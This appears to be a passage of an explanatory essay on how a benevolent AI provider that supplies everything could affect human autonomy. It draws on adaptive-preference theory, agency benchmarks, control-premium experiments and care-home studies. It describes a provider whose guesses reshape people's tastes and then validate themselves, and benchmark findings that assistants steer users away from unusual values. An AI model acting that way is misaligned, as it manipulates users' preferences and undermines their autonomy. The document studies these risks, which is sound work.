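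4. The provider observes the new habits and the contentment, and takes both as evidence that its estimate was right.

Gmeiner and Harper describe part of this loop when they note that planning creates data for the next round of calculation, so errors can spread. A provider that sincerely tries to please people can change them without anyone intending it, because it learns from people it has already served.

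Suppose Mara would choose to spend 40 of every 100 evenings playing in a band and the rest watching films at home. The provider's records come mostly from a winter when she was ill, so it books rehearsal space and transport for only 20 evenings in every 100. Each month, her taste moves a tenth of the way towards what she gets, while the provider responds to her requests and complaints by moving its bookings a tenth of the way towards what she wants.

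| Months passed | Band evenings she wants | Band evenings provided | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 38 | 22 | 16 |
| 6 | 32.6 | 27.4 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 30.7 | 29.3 | 1.4 |

After a year Mara has almost exactly what she wants, but half of the improvement came from a change in what she wants. If the provider had corrected itself three times as fast as she adapted, they would have met at 35 evenings. If it had never corrected itself, she would have drifted down to wanting 20 and eventually been just as content. The speeds are invented, and someone with firm tastes might hardly adapt at all. But records of Mara's contentment can't show whether she or the provider adjusted.

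The knowledge the provider relies on might also shrink. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Acemoglu and two colleagues in which AI agents weaken people's incentive to learn for themselves. In the model, people add to general knowledge as they learn, so when they learn less, the shared stock shrinks and, in the extreme case, gradually disappears. If people stop comparing doctors or recipes, a provider can learn less from them about either.

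### When contentment is a sign of adaptation

Markets shape tastes too, as the Walkman did, and so do parents and schools. A change in what Mara wants is therefore not a harm in itself. The philosopher Jon Elster tried to separate the troubling changes from the rest in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when a person's wants shift, without their noticing, to fit what is possible. People who have instead learned what they prefer by trying both options don't change their minds again merely because an old option comes back. Mara would have learned something about herself if she still preferred films when she could have her 40 evenings with the band again, but would only have adapted if her old taste returned.

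The economist Amartya Sen used adaptation to argue against judging lives by how satisfied people are. He cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta in which widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers, although widows were an especially deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described poor Indian women who had come to accept conditions they later saw as unjust. Both concluded that we should ask what people can do and be, as well as how they feel about it.

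These women had adapted to deprivation, whereas a benevolent provider's recipients would have good food and good doctors. The recipients' contentment would hide a smaller loss, but one that might be harder to notice, because when a healthy woman says she is happy, others have little reason to ask about the band evenings missing from her life.

The provider could run Elster's test by regularly giving people some money, or an open choice among things they had stopped receiving. It could also randomly vary what it sends, to see whether its earlier guesses had created the tastes it now observes. It would learn more from these trials if they lasted long enough for people to get used to the alternatives. The best way for the provider to keep learning what people would choose is to let them keep choosing. Even a perfect prediction would not settle whether choosing has value apart from its results.

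### What a planner could aim for instead

A planner that wanted to avoid rewarding itself for lowered expectations would need a goal other than predicted satisfaction. One candidate comes from the capability approach, the theory that Sen and Nussbaum developed. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turned it into a formal model of when an AI system assists someone. The model describes a life by its functionings, the things a person does or is, such as reading or being healthy. A person's freedom, Q, is the set of all lives they could reach:

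Q = all f(x), for every bundle of resources x they can get and every way f they can use it

The lives a person can reach also depend on their abilities and their society, since a library doesn't help someone who can't read or can't get there. A life in Q is maximal if no other reachable life is at least as good for all of the person's goals and better for at least one. An AI system assists a person if, for every life that was maximal before, the person can now reach one that is at least as good, and for at least one of those lives, they can now reach a better one.

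An older man with a failing memory may find it difficult to shop and cook. If an AI system plans his meals and talks him through the recipes, he can keep cooking. A provider that sends ready-made dinners instead will feed him just as well. The dinners may count as assistance if cooking was only a chore to him, but they fail the test if it was one of the things he lived for.

The test can fail when a person's values change, because the formula doesn't specify which set of values to use. London and Heidari treat values as fixed and leave changing values to later work. A provider that stopped Mara from ever playing more than 30 evenings would have taken something from her by her original values, but almost nothing by the values she has after a year.

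A second weakness is that the formula for assistance would allow the provider to replace all of a person's options with a single life, as long as that life served each of their goals better than any of the old ones. London and Heidari also require that people keep a minimum of certain basic capabilities, including practical reason and control over one's environment. This requirement might rule out such a replacement, but then the minimum, rather than the comparison of lives, would be protecting the person's autonomy.

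Another approach ignores what people value and rewards the range of results they can bring about. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, explain that in machine learning "empowerment" refers to the mutual information between an agent's actions and future states of the world. Roughly, this measures how much difference the choice of action makes to what happens. If every action has a certain result, the most a person can have is

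empowerment = log₂(number of different outcomes they can bring about)

Two possible outcomes give 1 bit and sixteen give 4 bits. An AI system that maximised this measure would have no reason to make people want less. But the formula doesn't weight outcomes by importance, so a choice among sixteen yoghurts scores four times as high as a choice between two careers.

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed in 2025 that AI systems should promote human power, understood as the ability to pursue many different goals. In simplified form, a person's power is

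power = the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of reaching the goal)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1, so that dependable options count for more. With ζ = 2, one goal the person is sure to reach adds 1, while two goals with even odds add only 0.5 together. The full proposal looks far ahead and gives extra weight to people with little power, so that a system can't do well simply by making a few people very powerful.

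This objective can go wrong when people want to close off options. A woman who takes a monastic vow gives up many goals she could have reached, and so does a couple who put all their savings into a small farm. A system that maximised their power might discourage them from making these commitments, even though they want to.

Where shops are well stocked, both ways of counting options would usually favour giving people money, because they can buy so many different things with it. A provider that consistently followed either method would therefore tend to stop being a complete provider.

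### How current assistants support people's agency

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon and colleagues test AI assistants on six behaviours that they think support human agency. One AI model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another marked the assistants' replies. The 25 models tested date from 2024 to the summer of 2025, when the newest, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out. Their developers have since released newer models.

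| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Helping with an unusual value without steering the user elsewhere | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim unprompted | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life choice to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
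| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to act as, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

The low score for clarifying questions is a bad sign, because a provider that never asks has to guess. But scores were improving quickly. Twelve of the older models scored under 10%, while GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%.

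The test of value manipulation is the most relevant to people with unusual tastes. In each message, an imaginary user cares strongly about something odd, such as palindromes, and must weigh it against an ordinary benefit, such as money. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst here, averaging 25.1%, because they often steered the user towards the ordinary benefit. A provider with the same habit would serve typical households well but would keep steering eccentric ones away from what they value.

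Scores for maintaining social boundaries also fell, from around 90% for versions of Claude 3.5 to between 12% and 24% for the Claude 4 models. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that developers can't count on general improvements in AI to increase support for agency. They warn against treating the scores as targets, since people disagree about what agency requires. For instance, some users would rather have an AI guess quickly than ask them a question.

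Each test covers a single reply to an invented user, so an assistant could score well on every test while contributing to a change like the one in Mara's tastes over a year of deliveries.

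## What the right to decide is worth apart from its results

If the provider's predictions were perfect, a family that would have bought salmon would get salmon. The family would get goods worth just as much to it, but it would still lack the right to choose its dinner. If it values this right, it should accept slightly worse groceries to keep it. Economists use the term "control premium" for the payoff a person gives up to keep a decision right.

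The value people place on the right to decide, apart from its results, is hard to measure because they usually also have practical reasons to decide for themselves. A woman who won't let her brother-in-law invest her savings may simply be afraid that he will lose them. Researchers therefore have to ensure that choosing can't affect the result, then see whether people still give something up to choose.

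### How to measure a control premium

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) measured what the right to decide is worth apart from its results, using pairs of people, mostly students in Zurich. In a pair we can call Anna and Ben, Anna starts with the right to run a project and can keep that right or hand it to Ben. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions, usually one that pays Anna more and one that pays Ben more. That person also sets the project's chance of success, and pays more for a higher chance.

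1. Anna decides how she would run the project herself. This gives her one sum if it succeeds and another if it fails, which the researchers call the control lottery.
2. Without knowing Ben's plans, she names the lowest chance of success at which she would let him take over. At exactly that level she is indifferent between keeping control and giving it up. What she would get from Ben there is the delegation lottery.
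3. Later, the researchers show her both lotteries as plain gambles, mixed in with others, and don't tell her where they came from. For each one she states her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would take instead of the gamble.
4. The researchers compare the two answers.

Because Anna was indifferent in the second step,

certainty equivalent of the control lottery + intrinsic value of the decision right = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery

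If she cares only about the payoffs, the two certainty equivalents should be equal. If the delegation lottery is worth more to her, she must also value being in charge for its own sake.

In one version of the game, success pays Anna 220 points if she runs the project and 190 if Ben does, while failure pays her 100 either way. A success chance of p% costs p²/100 points. Suppose Anna neither likes nor dislikes risk, so that her certainty equivalent is simply the average payoff. She does best by choosing a 60% chance, which costs 36 points:

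0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136

If Ben runs the project with a 40% chance, she pays no cost and gets the same average:

0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136

So if she cared only about points, she would hand over the project at 40%. Suppose that she insists on 60% instead. The delegation lottery is then worth

0.6 × 190 + 0.4 × 100 = 154

and her control premium is 154 − 136 = 18 points. If Ben planned on a 50% chance, he would earn her 145 points on average, but she would still keep control and settle for 136.

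Among the 69 people who played Anna's part, the delegation lotteries were worth 16.7% more on average than the control lotteries, and 83% put a positive value on deciding. But the gap was only 7.1% when the researchers compared average payoffs instead of certainty equivalents.

Bartling and colleagues also checked other explanations. People who were more afraid of losses did not have higher premiums. Most people also did not think they could influence luck, since 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves.

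The premium was smallest in the games where Anna's and Ben's interests differed most, which is the opposite of what one might expect. It was not significantly lower when they wanted the same thing than when their interests differed a little. If a provider shared its recipients' aims, they would have no practical reason to keep control, but on this evidence they might want to keep it anyway.

### Why people want to keep control

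Other researchers have found premiums with different methods. In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler let people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their own estimates of who would answer correctly, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings.

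Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2016), in *The Intrinsic Value of Control*, found a much larger premium. They asked 26 people in London to pick one of two shapes, with £10 at stake each time. The right answer was random, so a person's own pick was worth £5 on average, and participants correctly estimated that they were right about half the time. They could also hire an advisor whose success rate and fee they knew. On average, they were willing to do so only when the advisor was worth at least about £7.50 after the fee. The premium was similar when the aim was to avoid losing money. But the sample was small, and some people may have disliked paying a fee more than giving up the choice.

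To find out what people want from control, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the Zurich experiment in France and Japan. They analysed the choices of 274 students in Anna's role and considered three possible motives:

- Power is the wish to decide for somebody else.
- Independence is the wish not to have another person decide for you.
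- Self-reliance is the wish to carry out your own decision.

Some students faced a human Ben, so all three motives could affect their choices. Others faced a simple computer program and their choices affected nobody else, so self-reliance was the only possible motive. In a third version, the program decided on behalf of a passive human partner, so students could have power over someone but had no human decision-maker to be independent of. The researchers calculated the strength of each motive by subtracting one group's premium from another's.

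| Motive | Premium in France (points) | Premium in Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence | −1.1 | −12.1 |

Only the figures for self-reliance differ significantly from zero. These students kept control because they wanted to carry out their own decisions, whether or not a person would have decided instead. If that is generally true, replacing a human official with a machine would not remove the loss. However, the program in the experiment set the chance of success at random, so it was not a capable AI. Ferreira and colleagues also mention an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel that used a different design and found that independence did matter.

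### Some people pay not to choose

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, devised a simpler test. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries while a computer adjusted one of them to find a pair that the participant liked about equally. The researchers then asked whether the participant would rather choose from this pair or let a stranger choose, with various prices and bonuses for choosing. Since the participant liked both lotteries about equally, the stranger could not make a worse choice than the participant would. The experiment is therefore fairly close to the case of a provider that never misjudges what people want.

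| What participants did | Share of the 1,422 people | Average amount, as a share of what the lottery was worth |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would not pay either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Paid to let the stranger choose | 27.1% | 9% |

The average premium across all participants was 5%. Freundt and colleagues think it is smaller than in earlier experiments because their own method removed more of the practical benefits of choosing.

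People vary widely around the average. Suppose 100 people each face a decision worth 100 credits, and a provider makes all the decisions perfectly. Those who wanted to choose together lose about 750 credits' worth of control, while those who wanted to be rid of the decision gain about 240. If the provider asked each person first, it could avoid the loss and keep the gain. Guessing their preferences might be hard, because the premium was unrelated to people's answers on five standard questionnaires about freedom and control. Men paid somewhat more than women, but other personal characteristics explained little.

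These results may also reflect how people feel about randomness itself, since a stranger's choice is much like a random draw. To test this, Freundt and colleagues ran the experiment again with 195 people who could hand the decision to a coin toss. The average premium fell from 67 points to 33. People in the main experiment therefore seem to have paid partly to keep another person from deciding for them, a motive that Ferreira and colleagues could not detect. The two results are hard to reconcile, and responses to a coin or a program that acts at random are weak evidence of how people would respond to an AI system that knows them well.

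### Whether people mind an AI more than a person

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) compared people's willingness to delegate decisions to an AI system and to another person. Participants made hiring decisions in one experiment and forecasts in another, and their earnings depended on the results. They delegated too little to both the AI and the other person, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of algorithms may mostly be a reluctance to give up decisions to anyone.

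Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, also found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. In the first of their three experiments, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their income and said whether they would prefer help from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers varied how much profit each would bring and whether it would only give advice or would move the money without asking. Overall, participants had no significant preference for either. They preferred to have the final say, but this explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in their answers, compared with 20% to 26% for profit.

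This doesn't show that people care little about control in general. The expected return was either 3% or 21%, and few people would turn down seven times the profit to keep the final say. If the returns had been 10% and 11%, control might have mattered more. The three experiments covered dating as well as money, and people weighed control against results differently in the two.

People may be less willing to delegate decisions to a provider that is perfectly personalised. TWI's *trust in interactions with ai systems*, a project summary from a Swiss economics institute, describes an experiment in which people could let an algorithm choose lotteries for them. Most were willing to delegate to an algorithm that sought the highest average payoff. Clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to predict what they would have chosen from their earlier decisions, and the researchers ruled out dissatisfaction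 with its picks as the main reason. People may welcome help from a machine that calculates better than they do, but see less point in one that does what they could have done themselves. A provider that sends exactly what each household would have bought is much closer to the second algorithm.

### When choosing is a burden

Deciding takes effort. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025), in *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, gave 674 people 16 investment problems. For each one, they could pay 25 cents to have their own choice carried out, or accept for free the choice of "Pat", an earlier participant with typical tastes. People who had already chosen an option for every problem, and could keep control without further thought, gave it up 31% of the time. People who had to study the problem and choose on the spot to keep control gave it up 55% of the time. The rate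 was 46% among people who had chosen before but had to choose again.

Letting Pat decide saved these people the fee, so they did not pay to avoid choosing. But the fee was the same in every group, so it can't explain why the rates differ. When a random draw replaced Pat, fewer people gave up control, but having to choose afresh still raised the share who did from 21% to 36%.

In another version, people could see what Pat had picked. Even those whose own choice was already on record let Pat decide 60% of the time. In about half of the cases, Pat had picked the same option as they had, so the 25 cents would have bought them only the right to decide. Many people evidently thought that right was worth less than 25 cents, an eighth of the $2 they were investing.

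Dykstra and colleagues then asked other people to predict who would give up control. These predictors expected women to do so 11 to 12 percentage points more often than men, and people without a degree to do so more often than graduates. Neither difference appeared consistently in the actual choices, although younger people did give up control more often. An official who offered to decide for people who seemed likely to welcome it would therefore often choose the wrong people.

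Psychologists have studied a related problem called choice overload, in which having many options puts people off choosing or leaves them less satisfied with their choice. In the best-known study, by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), shoppers were much more likely to buy jam after seeing 6 kinds than after seeing 24. But when Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined the results of 50 experiments, the average effect was close to zero, though it varied widely between experiments. In a later meta-analysis, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) found that having many options does more harm when the options are hard to compare and people don't already know what they like.

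Choice overload is a reason to offer people fewer options, but not to take the decision away from them. An AI system could narrow 400 flats to three and let the tenant pick, or repeat last week's grocery order until someone in the household changes it. The household would keep the right to decide without having to use it every week. In the experiment with Pat, people were most likely to keep control when they could do so without thinking through the problem again.

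### Three reasons to value a choice

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished three reasons people value choice, which help explain what these experiments could have missed. Choice has instrumental value when it gets people a result they like better, representative value when the result means something because of who chose it, and symbolic value when being denied a choice that other adults have would mark someone as incompetent or inferior.

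A perfect provider would remove only the instrumental value of choosing. One of Scanlon's examples of representative value is an anniversary present, which a husband wants to choose himself even if someone else could find one his wife would like more. Suppose a provider correctly predicts which scarf Mara would have bought for her sister's birthday and delivers it on time. The scarf would still not show that Mara had spent an afternoon thinking about her sister, because Mara did not choose it.

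The symbolic value of choosing depends on how the provider treats other people. If most families get cash and only the poor get food boxes, the boxes suggest that poor families can't be trusted with money. If everyone gets the boxes, no family looks less capable than its neighbours, though people may still resent not being trusted to choose.

The experiments probably captured little of either. Picking a 60% chance of winning 220 points doesn't express anything about the person who picks it. No one lost face, because participants were free to keep control and mostly dealt with strangers. The premium could well be higher when people choose presents, homes, careers and partners, and could be zero or negative when they choose washing powder.

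### From one gamble to a whole life

If the average premiums from Freundt and from Bartling applied to a household, it would be as happy with between 86 and 95 credits in cash as with 100 credits' worth of perfectly chosen goods. Some evidence supports scaling the results up in this way. When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the value of deciding roughly doubled too, but this only raised the stakes from around 10 Swiss francs to around 20.

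The participants also gave up one decision at a time and kept all their others. Freundt and colleagues point out that if choice is like other goods, each additional choice is worth less to people who already have many. A household under complete provision has hardly any choices left, so it might pay far more to get one back. The experiments would in that case understate the loss, just as small trials of food aid understate the mismatch cost.

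Other considerations suggest that the experiments overstate the value of deciding. A household makes hundreds of small decisions a week, and the effort adds up in a way it doesn't over ten lotteries. The experimenters also drew attention to control by offering to take it away. As Freundt and colleagues acknowledge, someone might refuse to hand over a choice when asked, yet be no worse off if another person had made it without asking. People who grew up with a provider might rarely think about who picks their food, although that could itself be adaptation.

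Adding up premiums for single decisions may be the wrong method, because some philosophers value choice for its effect on a life as a whole. Bartling and colleagues cite Robert Nozick, who thought people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plan, and John Stuart Mill, who wrote that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life "has no need of any other faculty than the ape-like one of imitation". A novelist who leaves her meals, clothes and bills to an AI system so that she can write all day has given up thousands of decisions but still follows her own plan. A neighbour who chooses every meal himself, but lets the provider decide where he lives, what he studies and whom he meets, has kept far more decisions than she has but has less authority over the course of his life.

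## Autonomy, competence and relatedness as psychological needs

The lottery experiments measured what people would pay to make a choice. They can't tell us whether a person who stops making choices becomes unhappy or ill. Psychologists have mostly studied that question through self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s. The theory holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs, and that people in every culture do worse when something frustrates them:

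- Autonomy here means felt autonomy.
- Competence is the sense of being capable and effective.
- Relatedness is closeness with other people.

Researchers usually measure the needs by questionnaire. They might ask how much people feel "a sense of choice and freedom", or whether they have been doing what really interests them. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan, in an overview of recent research on the theory, note that newer questionnaires distinguish a frustrated need from one that is merely unfulfilled. For example, a manager who mocks a cook's food frustrates his need for competence, while a provider who serves him dinner before he has thought about cooking leaves that need unfulfilled. The theory links depression and distress most closely to frustration, so a kind provider might cause less of either than a harsh one but still leave people with little to be good at.

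### From controlled to willing action

The theory also sorts people's reasons for acting on a scale. A mother who makes dinner could have any of these kinds of motivation:

- Amotivation: she sees no point in it and goes through the motions.
- External motivation: her husband will complain if she doesn't.
- Introjected motivation: she would feel guilty about serving frozen pizza.
- Identified motivation: she thinks home cooking is good for her child.
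- Intrinsic motivation: she enjoys it.

Researchers often ask people to rate several of these reasons and combine the ratings into one score, such as

relative autonomy = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

If the mother rates the four reasons 6, 5, 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 7, her score is 12 + 5 − 2 − 2 = 13. A neighbour who cooks mainly out of guilt and fear of complaints, with ratings of 2, 3, 6 and 5, scores −9, even if she cooks the same meals on the same evenings. The score loses some information, since someone who rates every reason 7 and someone who rates every reason 1 both get zero, although the first is torn and the second is indifferent.

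### Depending on someone willingly

In this theory, the opposite of autonomy is being controlled. Independence means not relying on others, and a person can be autonomous without it. A man with failing eyesight who asks his daughter to read him his letters depends on her willingly. If she opens them without asking because it saves time, he is no more dependent on her, but he feels less autonomous.

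Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues tested the distinction in 2003 with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They asked participants how common various individualist and collectivist practices were, and why they would follow them. In all four countries, people whose reasons for following their culture's practices were more self-endorsed reported greater wellbeing, and this held for both kinds of practice. A son who consults his parents before changing jobs can therefore be as autonomous, in this sense, as one who decides alone. This is evidence against the objection that felt autonomy is only a Western taste for self-reliance. But the study measured everything in one survey, and being content may lead people to describe their reasons more favourably.

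When someone willingly accepts support, psychologists call it autonomous reliance. Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* that it depends on how the helper behaves. People rely more willingly on parents, romantic partners and close friends who respect their autonomy. According to research reviewed in *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, even people who need help with washing and dressing can feel autonomous, and being able to make meaningful choices matters to them, as does what they can physically do.

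### What the theory predicts for the household

Nobody has tested the theory on the household's four arrangements, but it has implications for each of them.

| Arrangement | Felt autonomy | Competence | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Depends largely on how controlling the employer is | Paid work and housekeeping both give the adults things to do well | Colleagues, and family when there is time |
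| Cash | Rises if the adults resented their jobs, falls if they loved them | They lose the job but keep the shopping, cooking and repairs | They lose colleagues and gain time |
| Mixed | Falls if they resent the food box and health plan | Slightly less to manage | Changes little |
| Complete provision | Depends on whether they can ask, refuse and get reasons | Few tasks are left that anyone needs them to do | More time together, but they can't feed guests or help a cousin without the provider |

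According to the theory, then, people can be completely provided for without feeling controlled. A provider that asked the family what it wanted, explained its refusals and changed its plans after a complaint could support felt autonomy better than a bullying employer does. The father can also feel autonomous while enjoying dinners he was never consulted about, as long as he really endorses the arrangement.

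Competence is a harder need for a provider to meet, because nobody can give someone else the feeling of having done something well. The provider could offer adults piano lessons or a difficult climb, but these would have to replace all the necessary work they used to do. People also seek this satisfaction themselves. Howard and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a programme that taught university students to arrange their days to better meet their needs, and the results suggest lasting benefits for some. Under complete provision, anyone who tried this would still depend on the provider for the things they used, such as a piano.

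The three needs may not matter equally. Howard and colleagues report a study of employees in which feeling autonomous and not feeling thwarted generally appeared necessary for doing well at work, whereas relatedness did not consistently appear necessary. Another study found that employees needed all three to thrive. Researchers have also considered whether doing good for others is a basic need. So far, it seems to raise wellbeing, but losing the chance to do it may do no harm. On that evidence, a household that could no longer give money to a cause would lose a source of pleasure but would not necessarily become distressed.

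### Experiments in care homes

Care homes are among the few places where adults already have nearly everything provided for them. Staff supply the housing, meals, laundry and medicine, and largely set the timetable. Residents often want more say than they get. *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents* reviewed 41 studies, more than half of which showed how much residents wanted to do things for themselves and take part in decisions. These included when to get up, what to wear, what to eat and who to share a room with, the kind of little things in which Tocqueville thought freedom most necessary.

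*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) reports the best-known experiment on the effects of personal control, which took place in a Connecticut nursing home. Langer and Rodin suspected that residents were in poor condition partly because they lived in a "virtually decision-free environment". At a meeting on one floor, the home's administrator stressed that residents were responsible for themselves, and gave them some choices and a plant to look after. At a meeting on another floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for residents. These residents also got plants, but the staff watered them. The two floors received much the same goods and differed mainly in who was in charge, so the comparison is unusually relevant to welfare provided by a benevolent AI.

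Three weeks after the meetings, residents on the floor with more responsibility were more alert, active and content than those on the other floor. Their average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65, while the other floor's fell from 5.99 to 5.84, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. Only 45 residents, about half of the total, gave usable answers.

Eighteen months later, nurses still rated the first group as healthier and more active, and fewer of its members had died (7 of 47, compared with 13 of 44 in the second group). The difference in deaths made the experiment famous, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers later published a correction that lowered the test statistic for this difference from 3.14 to 1.74, giving a p-value of about 0.08 (Green, 2014). The psychologist James Coyne considers the apparent effect on mortality probably spurious.

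The correction leaves a more basic problem. The researchers randomly assigned the treatment by floor, so they compared two floors, not 91 independent people. Kinder nurses on one floor, or a bad flu on the other, could have produced the same figures. The treatment also mixed several things together. A woman who waters a plant every day has a decision to make, but she also has a task and perhaps a little company.

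Richard Schulz separated some of these in another experiment, also published in 1976. Undergraduates visited residents of a retirement home over two months. One group of residents decided when the visitors came and how long they stayed. A second had no say but knew the schedule in advance, a third got visits without warning, and a fourth got none. The residents who controlled the visits were healthier and happier at the end than those who got surprise visits or none, but those who only knew the schedule did about as well. Much of the benefit of control may have come from having something to look forward to, which a reliable AI provider could offer without giving anyone the right to decide.

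Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up two to three and a half years later. The two groups that had benefited from the visits had declined sharply since the visits stopped, while the others had stayed much the same. With only about ten people in each group, a few illnesses could have produced this result. If the effect is real, it suggests that taking away something people have come to count on can be worse than never giving it. A provider that tried household budgets for two months and then cancelled them might do more harm than one that never tried them.

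Later research is broader, though mostly not experimental. Bradshaw and colleagues combined 18 studies of people in residential care and found a correlation of 0.33 between experiences of autonomy and wellbeing. If both followed a normal distribution, about 61% of residents who felt more autonomous than average would also have above-average wellbeing, compared with 39% of those who felt less autonomous than average. Experiences of being controlled had a weaker, negative correlation with wellbeing (−0.16).

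These correlations don't show what causes what. A depressed man may feel that nobody listens to him, and a woman who becomes frail may lose both her health and her say over her day. Cheerful people may also give higher ratings on every questionnaire. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomised trials, too few to combine. In both, staff helped residents experience more autonomy. Residents became less anxious in one trial and more physically active in the other.

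There are more experiments outside care homes, but most are brief. Patall, Cooper and Robinson combined 41 studies of choice in 2008 and found that giving people choices moderately increased their intrinsic motivation, as well as their effort and sense of competence. In many of the studies, children or students made small choices about a task. This is good evidence that choosing can make people more interested in what they are doing, but it is a weak basis for predicting how adults would be affected by ten years without everyday choices such as what groceries to buy.

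### How it feels to receive aid

Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki (2024), in *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, found that people in need often feel no better about cash than about food, which suggests that autonomy is not all that counts. Their five experiments involved 3,110 people in total. In the first, they offered 500 people in Kibera, a poor settlement in Nairobi, either groceries or money for food. Each offer was worth 600 shillings, about twice what a participant typically earned in a day, and participants did not know that others were getting a different offer.

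Almost everyone replied that they wanted the aid, but 88% of those offered food collected it, compared with 80% of those offered money. When asked afterwards how the offer had made them feel about themselves, 59% of the food group and 49% of the money group used words such as "respected" or "cared for". Hardly anyone in either group mentioned shame, though they were talking to the organisation that had just helped them. The gap in collection may simply have arisen because the researchers had not told people how much the aid was worth, and some of those offered money might have expected a few coins and not bothered to make the trip.

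In the other four experiments, Americans imagined that they had fallen on hard times and were at risk of going hungry. They too were more willing to accept food than money from a charity. Kassirer and colleagues explain this by the relationship each gift suggests. People share food with family and friends, but they normally get money in exchange for something, so someone who can offer nothing in return may feel more ashamed of taking money. Consistent with this, participants who imagined getting food reported more belonging and less stigma than those who imagined getting money, each by only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

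The last experiment also varied the giver. Participants rated both their willingness to accept and their shame and similar feelings from 1 to 7.

| Offer | Willingness to accept | Shame and similar feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Food from a charity | 6.16 | 3.40 |
| Money from a charity | 5.53 | 3.68 |
| Food from the government | 6.03 | 3.50 |
| Money from the government | 6.17 | 2.94 |

Money from the government produced the least shame, and people were just as willing to take it as they were to take food. Kassirer and colleagues think this is because people have paid taxes and see the money as something they are owed. If so, that sense of being owed might fade once AI systems do the work and a generation grows up without ever paying tax on a wage. A dividend on a share that each citizen owns might then be easier to accept than a grant of the same size.

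In Shapiro's Kenyan trial, by contrast, cash left people feeling more autonomous and respected than the farming aid did. Both results can be right, because cash may do more for autonomy and food more for relatedness. Shapiro also asked people six months later, whereas Kassirer and colleagues studied reactions to a single gift, usually an imaginary one. A food parcel feels kind partly because somebody seems to have thought of you. People might not feel the same about a box that a machine packed for every household in the country.

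How a provider describes aid also affects the people who receive it. Thomas, Otis and colleagues gave cash to 565 people in poor parts of Nairobi for a study published in 2020, and randomly varied how they described it. They told some people that the money was meant to relieve poverty, others that it would help them pursue their own goals, and others that it would help them support their community. The descriptions about goals and community both raised people's confidence in their own abilities. Only the one about community reduced stigma, and it also led more people to choose videos on business skills over entertainment. A provider could easily adopt better wording, but the researchers measured these reactions soon after the payment, and the effects may fade as people hear the same words repeatedly.

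### Losing skill and confidence

Competence is a feeling, and it can differ from a person's actual skill. Someone who has not cooked for ten years may still think of himself as a good cook, while a skilled cook may lose confidence because a machine always cooks better. If an AI provided everything, people could lose the skill, the confidence or both.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on how AI affects skill. They studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the system, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. But the doctors were still practising every day, and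 a household that handed over all its cooking, budgeting and repairs would get much less practice.

People may lose more confidence in their own competence when help comes unasked. In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (2025), Diebel, Goutier and colleagues asked people to imagine working with an AI system that either helped unprompted or waited for a request. Those who imagined unrequested help reported a greater loss of confidence in their competence and less satisfaction with the system. An AI provider that anticipates every want is proactive by design, but it could avoid some of this loss by waiting until a family asked for dinner, even if it could already predict the request. Since the participants only imagined the help, their answers may not show how people would feel once they were used to it.

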